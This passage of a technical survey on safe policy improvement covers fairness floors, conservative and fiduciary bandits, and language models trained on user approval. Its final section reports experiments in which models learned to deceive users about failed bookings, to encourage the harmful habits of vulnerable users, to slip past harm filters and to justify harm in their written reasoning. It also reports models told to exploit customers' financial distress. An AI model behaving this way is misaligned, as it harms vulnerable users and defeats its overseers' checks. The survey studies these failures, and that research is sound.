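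Their algorithm builds on the softer variant of SPIBB, which gives the new policy a budget for departing from the old one in each state x:

Σ e(x,a) · | new(a|x) − old(a|x) | ≤ ε

The sum runs over all actions a. The error bound e(x,a) is large for actions with few records, so changing their probabilities uses more of the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.1, and e is 0.05 for two well-sampled actions and 0.5 for a rare one. Moving 0.2 of probability from one well-sampled action to the other uses 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.02. Moving it from a well-sampled action to the rare one uses 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.11, which exceeds the budget.

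The policy must also satisfy a condition for every objective k in every state:

Σ new(a|x) · A_k(x,a) ≥ 0

A_k is the *advantage*, the estimated gain on objective k from taking action a once and following the baseline afterwards. This condition stops the algorithm from worsening one objective to improve another in the estimated model. Keeping the baseline satisfies both conditions, so the method always has a policy to return.

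The resulting theorem guarantees that no objective falls by more than ε·v_max/(1 − γ), where v_max is the largest possible return. Adding objectives hardly affects the error bounds, which depend on the number of objectives only through the square root of a logarithm. But the tolerance is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the value used in both experiments, ε = 0.01 permits a loss as large as v_max, and ε = 0.1 permits a loss ten times that size. The proof also uses a theorem from the original paper on the softer SPIBB, so the gap that Scholl and colleagues found in that method's safety proof may affect this proof too.

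Satija and colleagues give a second version based on high-confidence policy improvement. It computes a lower bound for each of the d objectives with error probability δ/d. Their implementation tests up to ten blends of a candidate policy with the baseline on the same held-out records and returns the best one that passes. The stated δ does not strictly hold because of these repeated tests, and their t-test is also approximate.

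### Pits in a gridworld and patients with sepsis

Neither theorem establishes how safe the methods are in practice, so much of the evidence has to come from experiments. The first experiment uses 100 random worlds of 10 by 10 cells. An agent earns 1,000 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every other step. A separate reward subtracts 1 for each action taken in a pit. A run counts as a failure if the new policy does worse than the baseline on either reward, and the allowed failure rate is 10 percent.

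An algorithm that maximized only the weighted sum had a high failure rate however much data it received. With the advantage condition but no budget for departures, it still failed often when it had little data, and less often as the data grew. Both versions with guarantees had average failure rates below 10 percent, from 10 recorded trajectories to 2,000. With well-tuned settings, Multi-Objective SPIBB improved on the baseline more than the importance sampling version did. This is the stronger of the researchers' two tests because they built these worlds and could calculate each policy's true return.

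The other test uses hospital records of 20,954 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A policy chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The survival reward is +100 if the patient lives and −100 if not. The other reward is −10 for each treatment that appears fewer than ten times in the training data for patients in a similar condition. When the operator put all the weight on survival, the estimates were:

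| Policy | Survival return (higher is better) | Rare-treatment cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Weighted sum with advantage condition | 91.6 | 15.2 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Importance sampling version | 66.0 | 13.4 |

The unconstrained policy incurred twice the clinicians' penalty for using rare treatments. The two methods with guarantees kept the penalty slightly below the clinicians' level but gave up nearly all the apparent gain in survival. That gain is hard to believe, because the unconstrained policy's survival return of 97.7 would mean that about 99 percent of patients live, compared with at least 82 percent under the clinicians. Nobody treated a patient with these policies, and Satija and colleagues warn that their estimates are only a proxy for real performance.

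The choice of weights had a surprisingly large effect. With equal weights on survival and common treatments, Multi-Objective SPIBB had an estimated survival return of 86.8 and a rare-treatment cost of 2.5. Both figures are better than those of the policy it found with all the weight on survival. So a floor can hold even when the algorithm fails to find a policy that would be better on every objective.

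The policies also differed in how aggressive their recommended treatments were. In 722 of the model's 750 patient states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressors. A learner that maximized survival alone recommended them in 562 of those 722 states, and more than half of these recommendations were for large doses. Multi-Objective SPIBB with equal weights recommended vasopressors in 93.

### Using group returns as objectives

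Satija and colleagues name fairness as a possible objective, but neither experiment has an objective for a demographic group. One could add such objectives by setting reward r_k equal to the ordinary reward if the person belongs to group k, and to zero otherwise. The return on objective k is then p_k·J_k, the group's share times its average return. With equal weights, these objectives add up to the ordinary average return J, so a guarantee on the weighted sum would be the same as a guarantee on average return.

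In the example with a 5 percent minority, the majority's objective rises from 95 to 96.9 and the minority's falls from 5 to 4. The sum rises from 100 to 100.9, so the policy satisfies an average guarantee, but it fails a guarantee that sets a floor for each objective.

The operator would have to set the tolerances with care, because a tolerance of 0.5 on the minority's objective permits a loss of 0.5/0.05 = 10 per member. The minority's records also need to be tested separately. In the Hoeffding example, a bound on the minority's objective computed from all 10,000 users has a margin of 0.012, which becomes 0.245 per member after division by the minority's share of 0.05. Testing only the 500 members gives a margin of 0.055 per member.

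The construction is most useful when the policy is not allowed to use group membership, because the groups' objectives can then conflict. In that case, the advantage condition blocks an action that is good for the majority but bad for the minority under the estimated model. The training records must still include group membership. The construction suits one-off decisions better than repeated ones, where hidden membership can break SPIBB's assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

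### When the baseline is unfair

If each group's floor is its own baseline, groups that started with unequal results get unequal floors. Suppose a service succeeds for 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. A new policy that raises B to 60 percent and lowers A to 78 percent would violate A's floor, while a policy that raises A to 90 percent and leaves B at 40 percent would violate neither group's.

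Refusals also preserve the old inequality. If B is small, the test meant to protect it has a wide margin, so the algorithm will often reject policies that would help B. Each refusal leaves B with the old rule, which serves it badly, so "No solution found" is a safe outcome only for people whom the old rule treats acceptably.

An operator can set a higher floor instead. Satija and colleagues note that their method can also enforce fixed thresholds, and that it can return "no solution found" if the data do not support them. The operator could require a success rate of at least 50 percent for B. The method would then be more likely to return no solution, and the operator could not fall back on the old rule, which also fails the requirement. The operator would need another response, such as collecting more data on B.

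*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for adopting part of a new policy when the data do not support all of it. The method limits how much more often the new policy may choose an action than the old policy did. It uses records from the old policy to find the loosest limit that keeps the expected rate of constraint violations below a chosen level. The operator does not need to know how the new policy was trained. However, the violation rate is an average over all contexts, so the method would need a separate calibration for each group before it could guarantee a limit for each one. It also assumes that the environment does not change.

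### Relative improvement for every group

The method in *Maximin Relative Improvement* builds the floor into the objective. It concerns predictors rather than policies. For each group, it measures how much of the possible improvement over a baseline predictor the new predictor achieves:

relative improvement = (baseline error − new error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error for the group)

The lowest possible error is what the group would get from a predictor of the same type built for that group alone. The method chooses the shared predictor that makes the smallest of these ratios as large as possible. The baseline gives every group a ratio of zero, so if it is among the available predictors, the chosen predictor cannot give any group a ratio below zero.

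In the paper's example, a model predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their age. Age is about ten times as useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes as white workers', so minimizing the worst group's regret favors non-white workers. They get 82 percent of the possible improvement over the baseline, while white workers get −74 percent, which means their predictions are worse than the baseline's. Maximizing the smallest relative improvement gives both groups 57 percent.

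Unlike a Seldonian algorithm, this method always returns a predictor and has no held-out test that could reject a bad one. With finite data, its guarantee holds only up to an estimation error that shrinks as the groups' samples grow. The baseline in the example is the average income, which no group would have much reason to keep. If the baseline were an existing rule that served one group badly, improving on it by the same percentage for every group would not necessarily close the gap.

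### Outreach to Medicaid patients

*Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies group-specific limits to records from a care programme. The programme's staff decide each week whom to contact and how, such as by phone or home visit. All the researchers list Waymark, the source of the data, as an affiliation.

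Their method predicts each patient's risk of an adverse event and counts the patient's situation as safe if that risk is below a threshold set for the patient's group. A model then learns only from past decisions made in safe situations. The thresholds can either give every group the same share of safe situations or cap the rate of recorded adverse events in those situations. Neither option compares a group's results with its earlier results.

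With thresholds set to equalize shares by race, between 87.5 and 88.1 percent of each group's situations counted as safe. The cap on harm had little effect. Among situations that a single threshold for everyone would call safe, the harm rate was about 1.1 percent, and the cap allowed 2 percentage points more, or around 3 percent. Even when over 99.5 percent of situations counted as safe, the harm rate was only 1.6 to 1.8 percent.

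The study found no significant difference in estimated value between its method and simpler ones that imitate past decisions. Basu and colleagues caution against reading much into this, because adverse events are rare and their evaluation uses few patient characteristics. Comparisons by race between the method and a reweighted form of imitation also show no significant differences. For the 99 Asian patients, though, the estimate of −0.156 has a confidence interval from −0.224 to −0.103, which is wide enough to allow for a considerable loss. Groups with fewer than 200 calibration records do not get their own threshold and use the one for everyone. A Seldonian test would reject the policy until these patients' records showed that they did at least as well as before; failing to detect a loss among 99 people would not be enough.

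## Per-user guarantees in bandit learning

A Seldonian algorithm tests a new policy on previously collected data before deploying it. A service that learns online has no such data for a new option, so it has to test the option on the first users who receive it. Conservative bandits limit the service's losses during this testing by keeping its cumulative reward above a set fraction of the baseline's. But when each round brings a different user, this constraint lets the surplus from earlier users offset the losses of later ones.

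Suppose the baseline gives each user a reward of 1 and the allowed slack α is 0.1, so the total reward after t users must be at least 0.9·t. The service treats its first 90 users as the baseline would, for a total of 90. It can then give the next ten users nothing, because the total after 100 users only has to be 90. The constraint holds after every round, even though those ten users lose everything the baseline would have given them.

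Finding a better policy lets the service incur more losses and still meet the constraint. If it finds an action that earns 1.2, each user who gets it adds 0.3 to the surplus, and each user who gets nothing uses up 0.9. Three users who get the action offset one who gets nothing, so the service could fail a quarter of its users instead of a tenth. A good algorithm experiments less by that stage, but the constraint doesn't require it to. The losses may also fall unevenly, because a personalized service has the most to learn about the kinds of user it has seen least and may experiment mostly on them.

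### Guarding the total

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) gives an algorithm that keeps the running total of rewards actually received above the line with certainty, whereas earlier algorithms kept the expected total above it with high probability. Before each round, the algorithm checks whether the total would stay above the line even if the next reward were zero. If so, it experiments. Otherwise, it plays the default action, whose reward is known. In the example, it would experiment on the tenth user and, if that user got nothing, again on the twentieth.

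Du and colleagues have in mind a start-up that must earn enough to cover its debt, or an asset manager who has promised a return. A running total makes sense in these cases because the gains and losses go to the same account. They also mention health care, where some patients supply the surplus and others bear the losses.

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) argues that checking the total at every step is too strict in practice, since a manager may only look at it every few days, and proposes checking it at fixed checkpoints. With a checkpoint every 100 users, the service could give its first ten users nothing and make up the shortfall with the next ninety. This is reasonable for the manager, but the service no longer even has to build up a surplus before it gives some users less than the baseline.

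In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) study systems that show a user two items and learn from which one the user prefers. Developers also use this kind of feedback to fine-tune language models. They argue for caution because every comparison goes to a real person, who has little reason to trust a system that keeps offering two poor options. Yet their constraint again applies to a running total across users. They score an item by its probability of beating the best one available, so the highest score is 0.5. If the baseline scores 0.4 and α is 0.1, showing five users the best item creates enough surplus to show two others pairs that score only 0.01.

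A pair of items gets the score of its better item. When the surplus runs out, the algorithm shows the baseline's item beside one it needs more data on, and the pair counts as safe whatever the second item is. This suits search results, where a user can quickly skip a bad item. But someone who has to read two long answers to find the good one loses time, which the score doesn't count.

### A floor in every round

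A *stage-wise constraint* rules out spending the surplus. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, take up a constraint first studied by Khezeli and Bitar:

expected reward in round t ≥ (1 − α) × expected reward of the baseline's action in round t, for every t

In the running example, every user's expected reward must be at least 0.9, however well earlier users did.

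To apply this to actions that nobody has tried, the algorithm needs a model. It describes each action by a list of numbers x and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with the same unknown weights θ in every round. Each result therefore says something about the other actions too. From past rewards, the algorithm estimates the weights and draws a region around the estimate that contains the true weights with high probability. An action belongs to the *safe set* if it would clear the floor under every set of weights in that region, which comes to:

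estimated reward of x − β·√( xᵀV⁻¹x ) ≥ (1 − α) × baseline reward

V summarizes the actions tried so far, so the square root is large for an action unlike any of them. The factor β sets the size of the region and grows slowly over time. With a floor of 0.9, the algorithm excludes an action with an estimate of 1.3 and a margin of 0.5, because it might earn only 0.8, but allows one with an estimate of 1.1 and a margin of 0.1. It then picks the safe action that looks best under a randomly perturbed estimate, a method called Thompson sampling.

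At the start the region is so wide that the safe set may be empty. The algorithm then plays a blend:

(1 − ρ) × baseline action + ρ × random direction, with ρ = α·r_l / (S + r_h)

Here r_l and r_h are the lowest and highest rewards the baseline can earn, and S is an upper limit on the length of θ. This makes ρ small enough for the blend to meet the floor even if the random direction is the worst possible. With α = 0.2, a baseline reward of 0.5 and both S and r_h equal to 1, ρ is 0.05. The blend then earns 0.475 on average, above the floor of 0.4. The algorithm keeps playing blends until its past actions vary enough in every direction, and from then on the best action is provably in the safe set.

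Moradipari and colleagues prove that regret, the total shortfall from always playing the best action, grows no faster than √T·(log T)^1.5 over T rounds. A version that uses confidence bounds instead of Thompson sampling achieves √T·log T. Both rates match the known guarantees for these algorithms without a safety constraint. The number of blended rounds grows only with log T, compared with √T in Khezeli and Bitar's analysis. But the bound on that number also contains a factor of 1/α⁴, so halving the slack can make the bound sixteen times as large.

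With no slack, ρ is zero, and an algorithm with a single baseline action would repeat it forever. Early learning therefore depends on the slack. A cumulative constraint lets the service impose the whole loss on ten users in a hundred, while the stage-wise constraint limits each user's loss to 10 percent of the baseline.

The simulations use artificial data with only two numbers per action. In a run with the values above, expected reward started close to 0.475, rose as the estimate improved, and stayed above 0.4 for the first 3,000 rounds. Over 100 runs, regret varied much less than with Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm. Over 10,000 rounds, regret was lower when the slack was larger. Since rewards followed the assumed weighted sum exactly, these runs test the mathematics but provide little evidence about real users.

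One variant of the method handles a baseline whose reward is unknown by comparing an action's worst case with the baseline's best case, which multiplies the bound by at most four. Another applies the constraint to a second outcome with its own unknown weights, if the learner observes this outcome after every round. A routing service could in principle use this second variant to protect residents of a side street, if it measured their delays as well as its drivers'.

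### Networks of agents and families of tasks

Whether "every round" also means "everyone" depends on what happens in a round. Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, consider a network of N agents, such as recommender systems, that share information with their neighbours. Each agent has its own weights. In every round, one randomly chosen agent picks an action and all of them play it. The introduction speaks of each agent performing at least as well as the baseline, but the formal constraint covers only the average over the network:

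average expected reward over all agents ≥ (1 − α) × the baseline's average

Suppose there are ten agents and the baseline earns 1 for each. An action that earns 1.2 for nine of them and nothing for the tenth averages 1.08, so it satisfies the constraint in every round. If it has the highest average, the algorithm should settle on it, and the tenth agent will then earn nothing every round. A user under a cumulative constraint, by contrast, may do badly on only one visit.

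The simulations, with 100 agents in most cases, show the network's expected reward staying above the floor. They don't report rewards for individual agents.

The method in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) protects each participant. It handles many tasks at once, each with its own weights, action and floor in every round. If each task is one user, one user's gain cannot offset another's loss. The method can still share information across tasks because it assumes that every task's weights are combinations of a few shared patterns.

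In the first stage, the algorithm plays blends of each task's baseline and random directions. It uses the results to estimate the shared patterns and how strongly each task follows them. In later stages, it plays whatever action looks best for each task without checking a safe set, so safety depends entirely on the estimates being accurate enough.

The guarantee is weakest for a small group whose tastes few others share, because the proof then requires much more data. The required amount grows at least as fast as the sixth power of κ, the ratio between the strongest and weakest shared patterns. Suppose 100 users follow two unrelated patterns equally strongly. If 50 users follow each, κ is 1. If 95 follow one and 5 follow the other, κ is √19, and the proof requires at least 19³, or about 6,900, times as much data in the first stage. The true requirement may be far lower, since this is only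 a sufficient condition.

The proof also assumes that the descriptions of the chosen actions are drawn at random from a normal distribution. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive after the first stage, when the algorithm chooses its actions deliberately.

In tests with 100 artificial tasks, Lin and Moothedath's algorithm never violated a floor, whereas two methods that ignore the constraint often did. Running Moradipari and colleagues' algorithm separately for each task also caused no violations, but its regret was higher. Lin and Moothedath found no violations on MovieLens film ratings either. That test is easier than it sounds, because the rewards contain almost no noise and the tasks are five clusters of films that all have the same weights, so there is no minority with different tastes to protect.

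### Fiduciary bandits

Stage-wise methods allow each user a small loss, but *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) allows none in expectation. Its recommender is modelled on a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act in a client's interest. The recommender chooses among several actions, or *arms*, whose rewards are fixed but unknown, so trying an arm once reveals its reward. Everyone knows the range of rewards each arm might have. Without the recommender, each user would pick the arm with the highest expected reward, so that arm is the default.

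A recommender that fully honoured this duty would give every user the arm that currently looks best. Bahar and colleagues object that such a system "is rarely able to learn anything", and they define two weaker guarantees:

- *Ex-ante individual rationality* lets the recommender draw an arm at random, as long as the draw's expected reward, given everything the system knows, is at least the default's.
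- *Ex-post individual rationality* requires every arm that the recommender might draw to meet this standard by itself.

In their example, arm 1 gives a whole-number reward from 0 to 30, arm 2 from 0 to 20 and arm 3 from 0 to 10, with all values equally likely. The mean rewards are 15, 10 and 5. Arm 1 is the default, and the first user has to get it. If its reward is more than 10, the recommender can't try any other arm under either guarantee. If its reward is 5 or less, the recommender can try both other arms.

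If it pays 8, the two guarantees differ. Arm 2 is acceptable by itself, since its mean is 10. Arm 3 is not, but the recommender can include it in a draw. If it picks arm 2 with probability p, the ex-ante guarantee requires:

10·p + 5·(1 − p) ≥ 8

So p must be at least 0.6, and the recommender may try arm 3 with probability at most 0.4. The ex-post guarantee rules out arm 3 altogether.

The recommender tries arm 3, the worst arm, before arm 2 because the order affects which arms it can try later. If it starts with arm 2 and the reward is 8 or less, which happens 43 percent of the time, no arm better than the default remains to balance arm 3 in a random draw, so nobody can ever try arm 3. If it starts with arm 3, arm 2 remains available whatever the reward.

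The full algorithm has three phases. In *primary exploration*, it gives the first user the default and then tries new arms, alone or in random draws, in an order worked out in advance. This phase ends when some arm beats the default or no permitted draw is left. In *secondary exploration*, it tries the remaining arms by mixing them with the better arm in draws whose expected reward is no lower than the default's. If arm 2 turned out to have a reward of 9, a draw with a 75 percent chance of arm 2 and a 25 percent chance of arm 3 would have an expected reward of 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8, the same as the default. In *exploitation*, it gives all remaining users the best arm found.

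Each user's draw must meet the guarantee on its own, so the recommender can't use one user's good luck to justify another's bad recommendation. As the number of users grows, the algorithm's average reward approaches the highest that any ex-ante rational method can achieve. A second version works even if users can refuse recommendations. It groups users into blocks and experiments on one randomly chosen member of each, so following the recommendation remains every user's best choice.

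### What each guarantee costs

Bahar and colleagues compare the average reward that each standard allows when the number of users is very large. For K arms and a highest reward of H, they construct cases in which each step to a stricter standard divides the average reward by a large factor. With K and H both equal to 100, their formulas give:

| Step to a stricter standard | Average reward can fall by a factor of at least |
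|---|---|
| No guarantee to ex-ante rationality | 63 |
| Ex-ante to ex-post rationality | 21 |
| Ex-post rationality to full fiduciary duty | 21 |

Losses of this size occur when each alternative is unlikely to pay off but pays a lot if it does. Suppose the default always pays 1, and each of 100 other arms has a slightly less than 1 percent chance of being one that always pays 100 and otherwise always pays nothing. Each of these arms has an expected payoff just below 1, so the ex-ante guarantee rules them all out and the average stays at 1. A system free to try them all would find one that pays 100 about 63 percent of the time and could keep using it, for a long-run average of about 63.

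These are worst cases, constructed so that the guarantee greatly reduces reward. If every other arm's reward is uniformly distributed from 0 to H, and the default's expected reward before any exploration is only slightly higher than theirs, dropping the ex-ante guarantee raises the average reward by a factor of at most 8/7.

### How far "per user" goes

Moradipari and colleagues write that a stage-wise constraint keeps experimentation from harming any single patient's health, but the constraint applies to expected reward. If the baseline cures 80 percent of patients and α is 0.1, the constraint allows a treatment that cures 72 percent. That means eight fewer cures per hundred patients, and outcome data can't show which patients would have recovered under the baseline. Du and colleagues guarantee realized reward, but only for the running total. No learner could guarantee that each patient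 recovers when the baseline treatment sometimes fails.

A floor set at a fraction of the baseline also allows small losses. In the earlier example of two bridges, the worse bridge earned only 0.001 less than the better one, so a floor at 90 percent would permit every trip across the worse bridge.

The guarantee depends most heavily on the model of the users. As with the earlier problem of hidden membership, a minority that the system can't tell apart from the majority gets the same estimate. If an action gives a reward of 1.2 to 95 percent of users and nothing to the rest, its estimated reward is 1.14 for everyone, which is above the floor of 0.9 in every round. The guarantee then covers only the average over users with the same description. This weakness is greater in fiduciary bandits, where every user is assumed to get the same reward from an arm.

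Finally, all of these floors apply to a single interaction, so they miss delayed harm such as the drug resistance described earlier.

For a person who returns often, a floor on every visit may be stricter than necessary. A service could instead keep a running total for each user and experiment on them only when their earlier visits have gone well enough to offset a bad result. If the total may fall 10 percent below the baseline, nine ordinary visits would offset one with no reward. Offsetting losses with gains is much easier to defend when the same person has both, although people who visit only a few times would contribute nothing to the learning.

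### The objection from later users

Protecting the current user can leave all later users worse off. In the example with three arms, suppose the default gives a reward of 11. Arm 2 has a mean of 10, so both guarantees forbid trying it. The first person to try it would lose 1 point on average. But arm 2's reward might be as high as 20, and if it is above 11, everyone afterwards can switch to it. Averaged over arm 2's possible rewards, each later user would gain 45/21, or about 2.1 points. With a thousand later users, the expected total gain lost by forbidding the trial is more than 2,000 points, compared with the first user's expected loss of 1 point if it were allowed.

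Bahar and colleagues accept that individual guarantees reduce total welfare, but argue that a user can reasonably ask why they should trust a recommender that sometimes knowingly gives them a worse option. They offer the ex-ante guarantee as a compromise and expect that authorities might impose it in some domains. They think it may be impossible to relax the full fiduciary duty in others, such as banking and health care. They also note that differences in users' defaults can only raise total welfare, because the recommender can then learn about more arms without asking anyone to accept a loss. Their model has no payments, but in the example a payment worth 1 point would compensate the person who goes first.

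Work on conservative bandits is more encouraging. Afsharrad and colleagues find that the regret from cautious rounds grows only with log T, while the rest grows with √T. Garcelon and colleagues ran a simulation in which the algorithm could evaluate its cumulative constraint exactly, and it learned almost as fast as one with no constraint. The usual version, which relies on cautious estimates of past rewards, had much higher regret. This suggests that much of the delay comes from uncertainty about whether the constraint holds, and better statistics can reduce that uncertainty.

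The two answers differ mainly because of what a learner can try in each model. Moradipari and colleagues' algorithm can move 5 percent of the way from the baseline in a random direction and learn something about every action from the result. That is realistic for a price or a drug dose, but a doctor choosing between medication and surgery has no such small step to take. The doctor could operate on a randomly chosen 5 percent of patients, and the average expected outcome across all patients might stay above the floor, but each patient chosen for surgery would bear its full risk.

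## Language models trained on simulated user approval

Bandit guarantees protect users only if the reward measures what is good for them. Chatbot developers rarely have such a measure, but they do have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which supply free data on user satisfaction. A user may, however, approve of an answer that harms them. The recorded reward then rises while the user's situation gets worse, and comparing rewards will not reveal the harm, whether it affects everyone, one group or a single user.

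*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns from this kind of approval. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users played by a second language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that needs only examples marked good or bad, then made replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. Each new round used the model updated in the previous one, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

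The experiment had four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations written by another language model:

| Setting | Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a problem such as gambling or drug use | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this | No mention of the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
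| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had behaved acceptably in nearly all cases outside action advice. The same training also made Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, more harmful.

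### When only 2 percent reward harmful answers

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. That is plausible for the failed booking, since no user can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into "gameable" users, who reward harmful encouragement, and "non-gameable" users, who don't. The model's input didn't label the users, but it included background notes that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

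Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect would fade at smaller shares. In one comparison using a model trained with 10 percent gameable users, a man three days off methamphetamine asks whether a small dose would help him get through the week at work. The model tells him to take the dose when given notes that he depends on the chatbot's guidance, but warns him about relapse when given notes that he is open to other ways of managing stress.

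The model could single out gameable users without the word "gullible". In follow-up runs where half the users were gameable, it learned even faster when the only clue was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. When the opening messages were identical, it had to tell users apart during the conversation and made many mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others, so some users received harmful encouragement that they would not have rewarded.

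The measurement may exaggerate the contrast between the groups. Another language model classified which replies were harmful, and for milder problems such as overspending, it counted encouragement as harmful only if it also identified the user as gullible. This can't explain the results for drugs or violence, where encouragement was harmful whoever received it.

### Why the average score conceals the harm

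Suppose careful advice earns a rating of 8 from most users but only 3 from the gameable 2 percent. Encouragement earns 9 from the gameable users and 2 from everyone else. The three possible policies then score as follows:

| Policy | Average rating | Gameable users' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Careful advice for everyone | 7.90 | 3 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 | 9 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 8.02 | 9 |

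The targeted policy has the highest average, so it would satisfy an average guarantee with careful advice as the baseline. It would also pass a separate Seldonian test of the gameable users' ratings, because their ratings triple. In the earlier examples, a policy that could tell groups apart could avoid harming the minority. Here the same ability lets a policy raise the average by causing harm, since encouraging everyone would lower it.

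The way training examples are selected may also give a small group a large influence. If 2 percent of users are gameable, about three of 160 conversations involve them. Ten of the 160 become positive examples, so if those three users give the highest ratings, their conversations make up almost a third of what the model learns to imitate.

A developer who reads transcripts instead of averaging ratings could still miss the problem. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two gameable users on average, but has a 13 percent chance of including none.

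### What the benchmarks missed

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two public tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. The toxicity test has the model complete 400 unfinished sentences. Training on user approval often had no effect on the scores, even when all users were gameable. With 2 percent gameable users, the scores matched those of the original model. This is probably because the test prompts don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

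The harmful behaviour carried over to new problems within each setting, and sometimes to a different setting. For example, the model trained on action advice also lied about failed bookings. The behaviour was therefore not confined to the exact conversations used in training, so that cannot be why the benchmarks missed it.

### How the mitigations fared

One attempted remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the model had become safer.

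The other remedy used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. Williams and colleagues tried identifying them with a plain instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed much of this, even though it had access to the tool's error messages and the filter's instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. In therapy talk, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from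 the borderline ones that remained.

The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before replying, the text nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's benefit. This reasoning may not reflect how the model produces its replies.

### Simulated users and real ones

The experiment shows that this training method can produce targeted harm if a few users reward it and the model can recognise them. The researchers chose the 2 percent figure, which is not an estimate of how many real people would reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and people who take the harmful action always have a good experience. In most settings, the model that training started from also played the simulated users, which may have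 made their approval easier to win than a real person's.

Real users may not fall into two fixed groups. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance with manipulative messages changed with framing, such as appeals to authority or urgency, and concluded that susceptibility is not necessarily a fixed trait. If so, many people could be at risk at different times, and a background note would be less reliable for identifying them.

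Real approval is also much scarcer than in the simulation, where every conversation received a rating. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1 percent of its messages. They trained a model partly on these hearts, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested it on live users. The version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28 percent more of them, or roughly 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. But its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent, and it began to end conversations unnecessarily because farewells tend to attract hearts.

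The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where emotional dependence seems most likely. The reward model for heart reactions also tended to penalise justified refusals. But Han and colleagues report average reaction rates, which don't show whether vulnerable people received different advice. Like the GPT-4o sycophancy episode the same year, their test confirms that training on real users' approval can distort a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model learns to target vulnerable users.

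A few users can also affect the answers everyone else receives. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to make a model spread false information.

The closest follow-up, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), looks for targeting in models that were not trained to seek approval in this way. It gave 15 language models a hidden goal of selling whichever option the model would not have recommended by itself. In one case, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

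To measure targeting, Jiang and colleagues compared messages that differed in one sentence, such as whether money was "extremely tight" or "not an issue". Across nine open-source models, an openly stated goal increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for customers who weren't. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who knew more. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money trouble to promote the goal, while GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted it.

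The models were instructed to do this targeting, so the study doesn't replicate the 2024 result about training, and its customers were also invented. It does show that newer models can exploit a customer's disclosed weakness without special training. It also supports the doubts about automatic filters. Language models asked to spot exploitative sales pitches without special training were right at most 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 79 percent for detectors trained for the task.

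### A Seldonian test for language models

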